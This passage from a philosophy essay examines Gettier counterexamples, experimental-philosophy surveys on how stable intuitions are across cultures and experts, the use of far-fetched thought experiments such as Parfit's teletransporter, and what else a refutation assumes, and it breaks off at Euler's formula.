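Relying on reasons alone is difficult because they need support too. Someone might say that Smith doesn't know because he deduced his belief from a false one. But suppose an usher counts 53 people in a hall, when there are really 52, and concludes that a hundred chairs will be enough. She deduced this from a false belief, yet she seems to know it. This verdict about the usher shows that the reason given about Smith is too simple.

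The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Malmgren (2013), reviewing *Philosophy Without Intuitions*, credits Cappelen with drawing attention to how hard it is to say, without begging the question, what it means to rely on intuitions as evidence. In her earlier paper, she argues that a verdict can rest on reasons without being inferred from other beliefs. The details of the case are part of the reason for the verdict.

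That view lets us test a judge by changing irrelevant details of a case and checking whether the verdict stays the same. If a teacher tells one student to take her feet off the table, she should say the same to the next student who does it, unless there is a relevant difference. Likewise, a judge who decides that Smith doesn't know should decide the same if we add that Smith has two sons or dislikes cabbage. A judge who changes the verdict has made a mistake somewhere, though a consistent verdict may still be wrong.

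The wording of the judge's record also matters. The justified-true-belief account is compatible with "I am inclined to say that Smith doesn't know" but not with "Smith doesn't know". Williamson (2004) argues that our evidence consists of facts about the topic, and that we retreat to facts about our inclinations only out of misplaced scepticism. A judge who records only inclinations needs the further premise that they are reliable to conclude anything about the definition.

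It makes sense to record a judge's verdict and reason separately. If a judge says that Smith knows, and gives as the reason that he counted Jones's coins, the reason shows that the judge took the belief to be about Jones. The verdict alone would have looked like a disagreement about knowledge.

### How errors compound

Fixing the wording is a decision, which leaves four checks that a judge can get wrong. Suppose that each comes out right 95% of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is

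0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

If errors on the four checks are independent, a judge who gets each check right 95% of the time makes at least one mistake on nearly one case in five. If each check is right 90% of the time, all four are right only about 66% of the time. For all four to be right 95% of the time, each has to be right nearly 99% of the time.

The judge's mistakes affect good and bad proposals differently. If the judge accepts a case only when it passes all four checks, a genuine counterexample is accepted 81% of the time. A bad one with a single flaw is accepted only if the judge misses that flaw and passes everything else, which happens about 4% of the time. The share of accepted counterexamples that are bad also depends on how many proposals are genuine. If 100 out of 1,000 are genuine, the judge accepts about 81 of those and about 39 of the 900 bad ones, so roughly a third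 of the accepted counterexamples are bad.

Several judges can be more accurate than one. If three judges who are each right about 95% of the time vote on each check, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99.3% of the time on any one check and about 97% of the time on all four. But Drucker and Mahowald note that even well-trained people can disagree about what makes a good counterexample. Judges can also agree and be wrong. If all three take Smith's belief to be about Jones, they will all wrongly reject the case.

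## How stable people's verdicts on thought experiments are

A philosopher who writes that Smith clearly doesn't know about the coins is giving her own verdict and expecting readers to share it. Since about 2000, experimental philosophers have tested that expectation by asking many people about such cases and counting their answers. If the answers depended on where people grew up or what they had read a minute earlier, they would be weaker evidence about what knowledge is.

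### Gettier cases in different cultures

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, gave American university students a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob therefore thinks that Jill drives an American car. He doesn't know that somebody has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. About three quarters of those with a Western background said he only believes it, as most philosophers would. Only 43% of those with an East Asian background and 39% of those with a South Asian background agreed.

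If this were right, Gettier's refutation might hold only for a Western concept of knowledge. But the East Asian and South Asian groups had just 23 members each. Ten of the East Asian students denied that Bob knows, and two more would have made that the majority view.

Later studies did not find the difference. Kim and Yuan repeated the experiment in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in the Gettier Car Case Intuition* (2015). Turri (2013) presented one of the original cases to 27 Indian participants in stages instead of all at once, and 85% of them denied that the character had knowledge. The philosopher Ernest Sosa had already suggested that readers from different backgrounds might fill in an incomplete story differently. If so, they would be judging different cases, and their answers wouldn't conflict.

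Almost all of this work was in English, but Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. In one of their Gettier cases, Paul's wife Mary hasn't come home, and a hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. He believes his wife is in hospital, but the patient is another woman with the same name. His wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital, so his belief is true only by luck. A second Gettier case concerned a colleague's faked holiday in Las Vegas, and two control stories described plain cases of knowledge and of false belief.

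The researchers' first question was whether the person knows. In the second, participants chose between saying that he knows and saying that he feels as if he knows but doesn't actually know. On the second question, between 65% and 95% of each national group said that the person in the Gettier cases doesn't actually know, and the four countries did not differ significantly. But on the first question, about two thirds of the Bengali speakers said that he does know.

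Machery and colleagues suspect that the Bengali word *jáná*, the usual translation of "know", doesn't always separate knowing from believing. If so, the second question would bring out a distinction that the first one blurs. The second question's wording can't be the whole explanation, though it may prompt some people to deny knowledge, because the Bengali speakers were far less likely to choose the denial in the plain case of knowledge.

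One weakness of the study is that its main analysis included only 245 of the 521 people surveyed. The researchers had excluded, among others, anyone who thought that a belief in one of the stories was unjustified. This was reasonable, since for such a reader the story is no counterexample to the justified-true-belief account. Including these people raised the number to 409 and left the overall pattern much the same. So it is fairly safe to say that many people in all four countries distinguish knowledge from justified true belief. As the researchers point out, it doesn't follow that all four languages have the same concept of knowledge, because their speakers could still draw the line in different places.

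### Three stories in nineteen regions

Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran a much larger test based on a 2015 experiment by John Turri and colleagues. In the experiment, a character named Darrel identifies an animal as a squirrel. In the ordinary version, he is right and there are no similar animals around. In the Gettier version, he is right, but the squirrel is the only one among many animals of a nearly identical species. In the false-belief version, he is looking at one of these lookalikes. Turri and colleagues had found no significant difference between people's verdicts on the ordinary and Gettier versions, but only 98 people took part in that comparison.

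The new study added two stories with the same structure. Gerald sees a real barn in a landscape full of barn façades, and Emma picks out a real diamond among fakes. Each participant read all three stories, one in each version. Student teams at 38 sites in 19 countries and territories surveyed 9,440 people. The researchers excluded nearly half, mostly because the participant hadn't answered all three comprehension questions correctly. That left 4,826 people, although the abstract gives the sample as 4,724. The percentages who said that the character knows were as follows:

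| Story | Ordinary version | Gettier version | False-belief version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel and the squirrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald and the barn | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma and the diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 57% | 43% | 18% |

In every story, fewer people attributed knowledge in the Gettier version, where the character was right by luck. According to the abstract, participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary version. This figure is evidently an odds ratio rather than a ratio of percentages, since 57% attributed knowledge in the ordinary version and 43% in the Gettier version, a ratio of about 1.3. The odds, meaning the number who said yes divided by the number who said no, were about 1.30 for the ordinary version and 0.75 for the Gettier version. Their ratio is about 1.75, or about 1.84 in the researchers' statistical model, which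 also allows for differences between the stories.

The choice of story affected verdicts more than the luck did. Introducing lookalikes lowered the share of people who attributed knowledge by 11 to 17 percentage points, but the ordinary versions of Darrel's and Emma's stories are 36 points apart, even though both characters have justified true beliefs and neither version includes lookalikes. Because of this gap, a majority says that Darrel knows even in the Gettier version, and a majority says that Emma doesn't know even in the ordinary one. Perhaps readers doubt that a shopper can recognise a diamond by looking at it.

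Participants mostly answered on a sliding scale from 0 to 100, and fewer than 3% of those answers fell between 41 and 59. Most people were firmly on one side or the other, so the disagreement didn't come from indecision.

These stories are also less typical Gettier cases than the ten coins story. Smith reasons from a false belief about who will get the job, whereas Darrel looks at a squirrel and sees that it is one. He is lucky only in that he didn't look at one of the other animals. So a weaker response to Darrel's case is no reason to expect a weak response to Smith's.

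Participants' answers differed very little between sites. But nearly a third of the participants were in the United States, most of the rest were in Europe, and the average age was about 25. Taiwan and Singapore together supplied 141 people, and no sites were in South Asia, Africa or Latin America. The study is good evidence that luck affects people's verdicts, and that it does so across many Western student populations. It adds little evidence about the contrast between Western and South Asian verdicts that started the debate.

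### Order, mood and wording

Even if people from different places agree, the same person might give a different verdict on a different day. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions*, tested this with a case called Truetemp. A falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature, but he has no idea this has happened. He comes to believe, correctly, that it is 71 degrees in his room. Compared with readers who saw his story first, those who had just seen a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that Charles knows the temperature, and those who had just seen a clear case of someone who doesn't know were more willing.

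Ziółkowski (2021) repeated the experiment of Swain et al. (2008) and did not find the effect. Wright (2010) did find that order changed verdicts on Truetemp, but not on clear cases. People were also more confident about the cases where their verdicts stayed the same. If that is generally true, people's confidence helps predict which of their verdicts might shift, although it can't show that a stable verdict is right.

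Other researchers tried to change moral verdicts by changing people's mood, work that Knobe (2021) reviews in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*. To induce disgust, they had participants sit at filthy desks, listen to vomiting, or watch a man fall into a toilet in the film *Trainspotting*. In one early study, the moral judgments of people who could wash their hands after the film differed by 0.85 of a standard deviation from those of people who could not. A later replication found a difference of 0.01. A 2015 analysis by Landy and Goodwin combined 51 studies with 5,102 participants and found a small average effect of disgust, which disappeared once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

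Knobe concludes that verdicts are surprisingly stable across situations, but he defines stability narrowly. He calls verdicts unstable if people in different groups or situations tend to answer the same question differently. If people give incompatible answers to two different questions, he calls the verdicts inconsistent, and he agrees that this is common. For example, he and Shaun Nichols described a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens. Most people who were asked in general terms said that nobody in such a universe could be fully morally responsible, but most of those asked about Bill, who lives there and has killed his wife and children, said that he was fully responsible.

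The effects of rewording a case are also a form of inconsistency. People prefer a plan described as saving 200 out of 600 people to the same plan described as letting 400 die. Knobe cites evidence that effects of this general kind recur across many cultures, so the inconsistency may be stable. That stability doesn't help someone checking a counterexample, because the critic chooses the wording. If people reverse their verdict when the same facts are described differently, the case can't refute an analysis until we know which description to trust.

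### Professional philosophers as judges

Some philosophers reply that these surveys used the wrong participants. They argue that training in philosophy improves verdicts on thought experiments, just as training in mathematics improves judgments about proofs. This view is now known as the expertise defence. In *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof*, Williamson (2011) argued that the critics have to show that philosophers share the failings of untrained participants.

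The survey data give the defence some support. Nearly half the participants in the study by Hall and colleagues didn't pass a check of three comprehension questions. Among those who did, 18% still said that a character with a false belief knows. Either they had lost track of the story or they were using "know" loosely, like the football fan who "knew" his team would win. Philosophers have practice in avoiding both mistakes.

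Practice seems to help less against order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order of the cases changed the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. It also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which is worrying because the cases were supposed to test the principles.

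In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) used trolley cases and a choice between public health programmes described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The order and wording of the scenarios influenced philosophers' verdicts as much as those of other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the scenario didn't reduce these effects. The effects were no smaller among participants who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion. This is strong evidence that training doesn't make moral verdicts immune to such influences. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of Gettier cases, where the verdict may be much clearer.

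Philosophers judge some cases of knowledge differently from other academics and laypeople. In *Expert or Esoteric?*, Starmans and Friedman (2020) compared 204 philosophers with 1,581 academics in seven other disciplines and 336 people outside universities. The other academics and the laypeople attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases in which philosophers denied it. They also became much less willing to attribute knowledge when reminded that the character could be mistaken, but the reminder did not have this effect on philosophers.

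The study's title suggests two explanations for the difference between philosophers and other people. Philosophers may have learned to notice something that others miss, or they may have acquired a technical concept of their own. Students who don't share the standard verdicts may also be less likely to stay in philosophy, which would produce agreement in the profession even if nobody had learned anything. The comparison shows that the groups differ but not why. Knobe reports one finding that slightly favours the experts. People who do well on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong are more likely to give the orthodox verdict on Gettier cases.

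Experts also don't always give their discipline's standard verdicts. *Intuitive Expertise and Intuitions about Knowledge* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2016) found that specialists in epistemology were better judges than lay people in some respects. But the specialists tended to say that the character *does* know in cases like Gerald's barn, which philosophers have long presented as a case of not knowing. A developer who graded a model against the published literature would, in such cases, mark it wrong for giving the verdict that specialists tend to give.

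### What counts as stability

Researchers disagree sharply about how much verdicts vary between demographic groups, and the philosophical importance of the variation depends partly on its extent. Knobe (2019) cited 30 studies with a total of 12,696 participants and called the similarity between groups "downright shocking". In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) replied that the shocking thing was how selectively he had described the literature. They listed 100 studies that reported differences, with more than 93,000 participants even excluding the three largest studies.

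Part of the disagreement is about which differences between people count. Knobe had in mind groups defined by factors such as culture, gender and age. Stich and Machery also include personality, cognitive style and academic discipline, because any such variation might cast doubt on a philosopher's reliance on her own verdicts. In his reply, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepts that verdicts vary with personality and cognitive style but says he never meant to deny it. He concedes that he had overlooked differences between philosophers and other people.

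He does not accept that a list of statistically significant differences refutes him. A difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and in a big enough sample even a small difference will be significant. His favourite comparison is with children. Young children's answers nearly always differ significantly from adults', but often the striking result is how closely a four-year-old's pattern of answers resembles an adult's.

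In one thought experiment about names, all John has heard about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem, but a man called Schmidt actually proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who stole it? An influential 2004 study found that Western participants were divided, while most Asian participants chose the man who proved the theorem. But when Knobe pooled many later studies of this and similar stories, 56% of Western answers and 45% of Asian answers favoured the view on which John is talking about the thief.

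Chance could easily produce an 11-point gap between groups of fifty people, but almost never between groups of two thousand. Either way, the gap is small compared with the disagreement within each group. Two Western answers picked at random will match about 51% of the time (0.56² + 0.44² ≈ 0.51), while a Western and an Asian answer will match about 49% of the time. So although the cultural difference is real, knowing that two people come from different cultures barely changes how likely they are to agree.

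Hannikainen and colleagues (2019) described a fully determined universe to people in many countries and asked whether someone living there could have free will. Knobe reanalysed their data and found that 47% said yes and 53% said no, with no significant difference between regions of the world. These verdicts are very stable in his sense, but they are almost evenly divided, so about half of the participants were wrong, whichever answer is right.

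On culture, gender and age, the evidence favours Knobe, at least for verdicts about knowledge. Adleberg and colleagues (2015) examined fourteen cases in which others had suspected a difference between men and women, and found a difference in only one. But Stich and Machery are right that Knobe's first survey left out a great deal, and that failures to reproduce a difference need careful reading. A reply to *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, a post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, points out that researchers who study demographic groups look for relatively small effects. A replication with too few participants will often miss a small effect that is real.

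The differences that Knobe sets aside may matter most for someone choosing judges. In the free-will study, 42% of the people who scored lowest on the test of reflection said that free will is impossible in a determined universe, compared with 63% of those who scored highest. A developer who hires philosophers to check counterexamples is selecting people by academic field and probably by reflectiveness, both of which are known to affect verdicts. The panel's members may therefore agree partly because of how the developer chose them.

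### Which verdicts a judge can rely on

People agree most on plain cases. In the control story, a man in a well-lit shop sees that a table is red, and fewer than one in forty of the Bengali speakers denied that he knows it. Gettier cases that depend on a mistaken belief, such as Paul's, can also produce large majorities when the question makes clear which sense of "know" is meant. People are much more divided about fake barns, the reference of "Gödel" and free will in a determined universe.

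More judges won't help with the divided cases. Suppose a panel of 101 people, with the same views as the participants in the squirrel study, votes on whether Darrel knows in the Gettier version. Since 60% of such people say that he does, the panel will say so about 98% of the time and reject the counterexample. A second panel will almost certainly agree, but this doesn't confirm the verdict, because both results reflect the same 60%. A similar panel would nearly always decide that Emma doesn't know in the ordinary version, and so would accept a "counterexample" that involves no luck.

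Comparing two versions of a case is more informative. If judges are less likely to say that Emma knows when there are fakes in the tray, the fakes are affecting the verdict, whatever the judges think about shoppers and diamonds. The experimenters used matched stories for this reason, and anyone checking a proposed counterexample can do the same by writing a version without the feature that supposedly makes the difference. Giving each version to different judges prevents their verdict on one from influencing their verdict on the other. The comparison still doesn't establish whether Emma knows in the Gettier version, but it shows what people are responding to, and sometimes that the critic has misidentified it.

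Even near-unanimous agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is correct. In one puzzle from the test of reflection, someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, the bat is a dollar dearer, and you have to work out the price of the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents. Everyone in a room could agree on that answer and be wrong, since the ball costs five cents. We can find that mistake by adding up the prices, but we can check the claim that Smith doesn't know about the coins only against further verdicts and arguments.

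The lack of a calculation matters less if the definition is only meant to capture what English speakers mean by "know", because it is hard to see how nearly all of them could be wrong about their own word after reading a case carefully. It matters more for justice or free will, where the criteria everyone shares may be mistaken.

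## Whether far-fetched cases count as evidence

Suppose someone defines neglecting a child as withholding food from it. A definition of neglect has to hold in every possible case, including that of a people much like us whose children live on sunlight and fall ill if they eat. Those parents would withhold food without neglecting their children, so the definition is too broad. But if a nurse tells new parents, "Don't withhold food from your child," the same case is no objection to her rule, because she was talking about human babies.

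The same story refutes the definition but not the rule because the two claims cover different cases. Many moral claims cover more than the nurse's rule does. Heck (2010), in an answer on the website AskPhilosophers, points out that "it is wrong to torture babies just for fun" means that any such torture *would* be wrong, so a counterexample need not be actual. Another answer there describes a conception of morality tied to the world we live in. Someone who holds it can dismiss a case set in a nearly empty world, on the ground that our world will never be like that again, but can't easily dismiss an unlikely event in familiar surroundings.

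Whoever proposed the definition might reply that she meant only human children. That excludes the counterexample, but she is then telling us which human acts amount to neglect rather than what neglect is. Even the narrower definition fails, because parents who withhold breakfast on the morning of a child's operation aren't neglecting the child. This ordinary case also shows that the nurse's rule needs an exception.

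In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), Jakob Elster considers two objections to using outlandish cases in ethics. The first is that moral principles are for guiding action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. We can answer this objection by checking what the principle claims to cover. The second is that we can't judge such cases well, which could be true even of a case that a definition plainly covers.

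### Why strange cases may be hard to judge

Fodor (1964) argues in *On knowing what we would say* that we have no reason to trust answers to questions about what we would say if the facts were very different from what we now believe. What we would say then depends on which new beliefs we would adopt, and being fluent in English doesn't enable anyone to predict that.

The word "mother" is an example. In 1900, the woman whose egg became a child was always the woman who gave birth to it, so nobody had to decide which fact made her the mother. In vitro fertilisation later made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth. In UK law, the mother is the woman who gives birth, but in 1993 the Supreme Court of California decided in favour of the woman who had supplied the egg and intended to raise the child. An English speaker in 1900 might have had a firm opinion about which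 woman would be the mother, but it would have been a poor guide to what the word already meant. W. V. Quine had a similar worry about science fiction in philosophy. In a passage quoted in Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, he objects to treating words as if they had "some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with".

In *Real People* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes objects that the imagined worlds in debates about personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time, are badly under-described. A story in which people split in two like amoebae leaves open how often this happens, whether they can prevent it, and what becomes of marriages and property. Readers can fill in the gaps in Gettier's story from what they know about jobs and coins, but they know nothing about a society of people who split. Wilkes therefore asks that a story be consistent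 with our current scientific theories as well as free of contradictions.

Her complaint is fair when the missing facts would affect the verdict, but often they wouldn't. The story of the sunlit children doesn't explain how their bodies get enough energy from sunlight, which ours couldn't do, yet their parents clearly aren't neglecting them. Beck, in *Transplant Thought-Experiments*, defends stories in which surgeons move a person's cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, into another body. Wilkes and Marya Schechtman had argued that these stories seem to support psychological theories of identity only because they leave out so much. Anyone who objects this way should be able to name a missing detail that would change the verdict.

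The most general attack is in Edouard Machery's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). Machery starts from the survey evidence that verdicts vary with who gives them and how the case is presented, and he looks for the cause in the cases themselves. *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* lists the three features he mainly blames:

- the situation is unusual;
- it pulls apart properties that usually go together;
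- readers find it hard to separate the story's superficial content from the content that matters.

Few people ever have to choose whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save more lives. Violence usually does more harm than good, and it is hard to compare the number of lives saved and lost without picturing the shove.

Machery doesn't think philosophers can make their verdicts reliable by choosing better cases. According to a 2017 book review in the LSE Review of Books, philosophers use cases to choose between theories that agree about everyday life. They therefore need situations unlike everyday life, and this makes their verdicts unreliable.

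Being unusual does little by itself to make a case worse evidence, as *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* argues in reply. Probably nobody has ever seen a nun ride an ostrich through a car wash, but we all know she would get wet. Separating properties that usually occur together is more likely to make a case worse evidence, though it doesn't always. Gettier separated justified true belief from knowledge using only a job application and some coins, and Machery allows that his own claim has exceptions. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* bases a more moderate view on what Machery and Williamson have in common. People can also disagree about ordinary cases, as they did about whether Emma can recognise a diamond in a shop with no fakes.

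*X-Phi within its Proper Bounds* (2024) goes further and argues that Machery's premises, stated precisely, are either self-defeating or unjustified. Even so, his three features are good reasons to examine a case more carefully, though not good enough reasons to reject it.

### Ordinary judgment and artificial cases

Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, argues that what philosophers call intuitions are applications of our ordinary capacity for judgment, which we also use to decide whether a neighbour knows that his car is blocking the drive. If we distrusted intuitions in general, we would have to distrust everyday judgments too. The blog post *Williamson on Intuitions* (2011) quotes his remark that the mere fact that someone judges something is no reason to doubt it. A reader replied that an intuition is a way of arriving at a judgment, and that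 we have good reason to think this way is unreliable.

Jonathan Weinberg, in *On doing better, experimental-style*, replies that the challenge from experimental philosophy is structured very differently from traditional scepticism and is meant to improve philosophical method. He is right that we can distrust some judgments without distrusting them all. Just as I may trust my eyes in daylight but not in fog, I may trust my verdict on Smith but not on people who split like amoebae. Williamson's argument does show that "that's only an intuition" is a bad objection. A critic has to explain what is wrong with the particular kind of case.

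Philosophers make some cases strange to isolate one factor, just as a physics teacher pumps the air out of a tube to show that a feather and a coin fall at the same rate. Most people think they must rescue a child drowning in front of them, but they are less sure what they owe a child dying overseas. The overseas child is further away, but the cases also differ in that other people could help and a donation might never arrive. Frances Kamm imagined a child-saver machine, which lets us suppose that a rescue is equally easy and certain at any distance and then ask whether distance matters in itself. The answer on AskPhilosophers accepts Kamm's case because we can imagine the machine in the world as we know it.

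Jonathan Dancy argues in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985) that it is hopeless to extract a principle from an imaginary case and apply it to a real one. As a particularist, he holds that there are few or no true moral principles. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) explains that, on this view, a feature that matters in an imaginary case need not matter in the same way in an actual one. For example, distance might be irrelevant when everything else is equal but still matter in combination with something that Kamm's machine removes.

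This is a serious problem for some uses of imaginary cases, but not for counterexamples. In a 1971 article, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that you wake up in hospital connected to a violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. If you may disconnect yourself, then a right to life doesn't always include a right to use someone else's body. That follows however unrealistic the story is. To conclude that abortion is sometimes permissible, we also need to assume that pregnancy is similar in the ways that matter, and Dancy's objection threatens this assumption.

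*How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) compares such problems to those of social science experiments. An experiment lacks internal validity if the experimenters are wrong about what caused its result, and external validity if the result doesn't hold elsewhere. Imaginary cases can fail in both ways, but the article denies that this is a decisive objection to using them.

### The teletransporter

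In Parfit's best-known story, he presses a button on Earth, and a machine destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The recording takes three minutes to reach Mars, where another machine builds a copy out of new matter. The man who wakes up there seems to remember Parfit's life and even has the cut from that morning's shave.

Nicholas Agar, in *Beam me up, Scotty?*, calls such thought experiments a deceptive way of doing philosophy that belongs in Hollywood. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, concedes that we will never be able to copy a brain exactly, but he says this is merely *technically* impossible, whereas a *deeply* impossible case would break the laws of nature. He adds that even a deeply impossible case can be useful, as when Einstein asked what he would see if he travelled alongside a beam of light. This is a good answer to the demand that stories respect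 current science. It doesn't answer Fodor, because a machine could be possible even if our words had no settled application to the people who came out of it.

We can use the story to test two definitions of being the same person over time. The bodily criterion requires the same continuously existing body, so it implies that the man on Mars isn't Parfit. The psychological criterion, in its simplest form, requires only continuity of memory, character, intentions and so on, so it implies that he is Parfit. To refute either definition, we need an independent verdict on whether he is Parfit, but readers disagree. Some think the machine is a fast way to travel, and others think it kills you. Ward, in *Imaginary Scenarios, Black Boxes and Philosophical Method*, observes that people who disagree about such basic judgments often feel forced to declare an impasse. An impasse seems right for this version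 of the story.

Parfit's second version is more informative. A new scanner records his body without destroying it, but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. He can talk to his replica on Mars over an intercom. Both men are psychologically continuous with the man who pressed the button, so the simple psychological criterion implies that each is that man. Then they must also be the same person as each other, but they aren't, because if you pinch one, the other feels nothing. The criterion is therefore too broad. A defender can repair it by adding that the continuity must not branch.

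This refutation relies only on simple logic and the judgment that two men talking over an intercom are two people. It doesn't depend on anyone's feeling about whether they would survive the trip. The objections of Fodor, Quine and Wilkes give us little reason to doubt the logic or the judgment.

Parfit accepts much of what these critics say. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he agrees that our concept of a person rests on a "scaffolding of facts" and that we shouldn't expect it to apply in imagined cases where those facts don't hold. He says he uses strange cases to find out what we believe, not what is true. He thinks most of us believe that any future person must either be me or not be me, whatever happens, and he argues that this belief is false.

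Imagine a series of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of your cells with exact duplicates, from none to all. Suppose you think you would survive the first operation but not the last. If there is always a yes-or-no answer to whether you would survive, then at some point replacing just a few more cells must determine whether you or someone else wakes up. That is hard to believe, and nobody could discover where the point was, because whoever woke up would think he was you. Parfit concludes that in some of these cases the question has no answer. In the same way, if a club stops meeting and some people start a similar one years later, we don't think there must be a hidden fact about whether it is the same club.

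The operations are imaginary, but they are relevant because they challenge a belief about every imaginable case. Someone who believes in indivisible souls could still accept a sharp boundary. Parfit grants that such a view might have been true, but he thinks we have no good evidence for it. Our reactions to the story show only that many of us hold the belief, so he needs the argument about the boundary, and evidence about what people are, to show that the belief is false. He is also cautious about some strange cases, and says he gave little attention to one in which two people fuse into one because it raises so many doubts.

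### What to ask about a strange case

A judge can decide whether to admit a strange case by asking four questions:

1. Does the definition or principle, as its author worded it beforehand, cover this case?
2. Would a more ordinary case make the same point?
3. Which facts about the imagined world does the verdict depend on, and does the story supply them?
4. Does anything support the verdict besides people's reactions to the story?

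If the answer to the first question is no, the case is irrelevant, even if the verdict is clear. If an ordinary case would do, the judge should use that one, as with the child's breakfast. The last two questions are about how far to trust the verdict. Parfit's second version does well on both, but his first is backed only by readers' divided reactions. The judge should record a case like that as undecided, because it neither refutes nor supports the definition.

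Although simpler, a ban on strange cases would let through definitions that fail only outside ordinary life, including the one that equates having a heart with having kidneys.

A ban on far-fetched cases would also make the objections available to a critic depend on the state of technology. Suppose someone in 1900 had defined a child's mother as the woman who both supplied the egg and gave birth. A critic could have imagined a child who developed from one woman's egg in another woman's womb. The definition implies that this child had no mother, which would have been an odd thing to say, even though nobody could have said with authority which woman was the mother. Under a ban, the critic could not have raised this objection until the 1980s, when doctors made such births possible, though it was just as good in 1900.

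## What to give up when a counterexample succeeds

When a proposed counterexample passes every check, defenders of the analysis have to give something up. They can give up the analysis, as nearly all epistemologists did with the justified-true-belief account after 1963, but they always have other choices, and sometimes one of them is better.

On Karl Popper's account of science, giving up the theory seems the obvious choice. As with the ravens, one contrary case contradicts a universal claim, such as a definition, but no number of fitting cases proves it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper concluded that scientists should look hard for observations that would refute their theories, and he called a theory that survives severe tests corroborated rather than proved.

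But observers make mistakes. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, imagines scientists who discard a theory for good as soon as anyone reports an observation against it. They would be in serious danger of losing a true theory to a botched experiment. Williamson calls such a method "error-fragile", a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg. Repeating the experiment exposes careless errors but not a flaw in its design, which will produce the same wrong result every time. Philosophers in effect ask for repetition too, by usually accepting a verdict only if most of the people whose work it affects find it persuasive. That protects them from one person's slip but not from a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

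### What else a refutation assumes

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a scientific theory seldom predicts anything by itself, and W. V. Quine later defended a broader version of this point. Mizrahi (2015), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, illustrates Duhem's point with an old objection to Copernicus. If the Earth moves round the sun, the stars should appear to shift during the year. Nobody could see this shift, so Copernicus's opponents concluded that his theory was wrong. They had assumed that the stars were close enough for the naked eye to detect it, but the stars are so far away that seeing the shift takes a good telescope.

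If T is the theory, A the auxiliary assumption (anything else needed to derive the prediction) and P the prediction, the argument has this form:

(T ∧ A) → P
¬P
therefore ¬T ∨ ¬A

When a theory and an auxiliary assumption together imply something false, at least one of them is false, but logic alone doesn't show which. Mizrahi argues that this applies to Gettier's refutation, where the auxiliary assumption is that judging hypothetical cases is a good way to find out truths about knowledge. Astronomers could use Jupiter's moons as evidence against Ptolemy because Galileo had given them good reason to trust the telescope. Mizrahi thinks philosophers have not given us similar reasons to trust their verdicts about hypothetical cases.

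This misplaces the assumption that people are good at judging cases like Smith's. The justified-true-belief account implies that Smith knows about the coins whether or not that assumption is true. If Smith has a justified true belief but doesn't know, the account is false, so Mizrahi is wrong to claim that even a genuine counterexample would not refute a theory. We need the assumption earlier, to get from "we judge that Smith doesn't know" to "Smith doesn't know".

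A fuller list of what Gettier's refutation assumes would be:

- a person can be justified in believing something false;
- justification carries over from a belief to what the person validly deduces from it;
- the case is possible, and Smith meets all three conditions in it;
- "know" and "justified" keep their meanings throughout;
- people's judgment that Smith doesn't know is good evidence that he doesn't.

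A critic can often do without one of these assumptions by changing the case. Someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock doesn't obviously deduce anything, so Russell's example doesn't depend on the claim about deduction. A defender can reject an assumption, but may then be left with a different definition from the one they meant to defend. For example, the case fails if only true beliefs can be justified, but as Williamson notes, the account's separate truth condition would then be redundant, which none of its defenders intend.

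The assumption about judgment is the hardest to test. Robert Cummins argued that we can check a telescope by pointing it at distant mountains and then walking up to them, but we have no comparable check on intuition. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, reports this argument and Ernest Sosa's reply that we can't check perception as a whole from outside either. Weatherson points out that we can at least check sight against touch, but it is hard to see how to divide intuition into parts that could check one another. Mizrahi adds that verdicts on Gettier cases vary between cultures, but later studies have mostly failed to find that difference.

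### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is a dialogue in which a teacher and his pupils try to save a theorem from counterexamples. Take a solid with flat faces, a polyhedron, and let V, E and F be its numbers of corners, edges and faces. Euler's formula is

V − E + F = 2.

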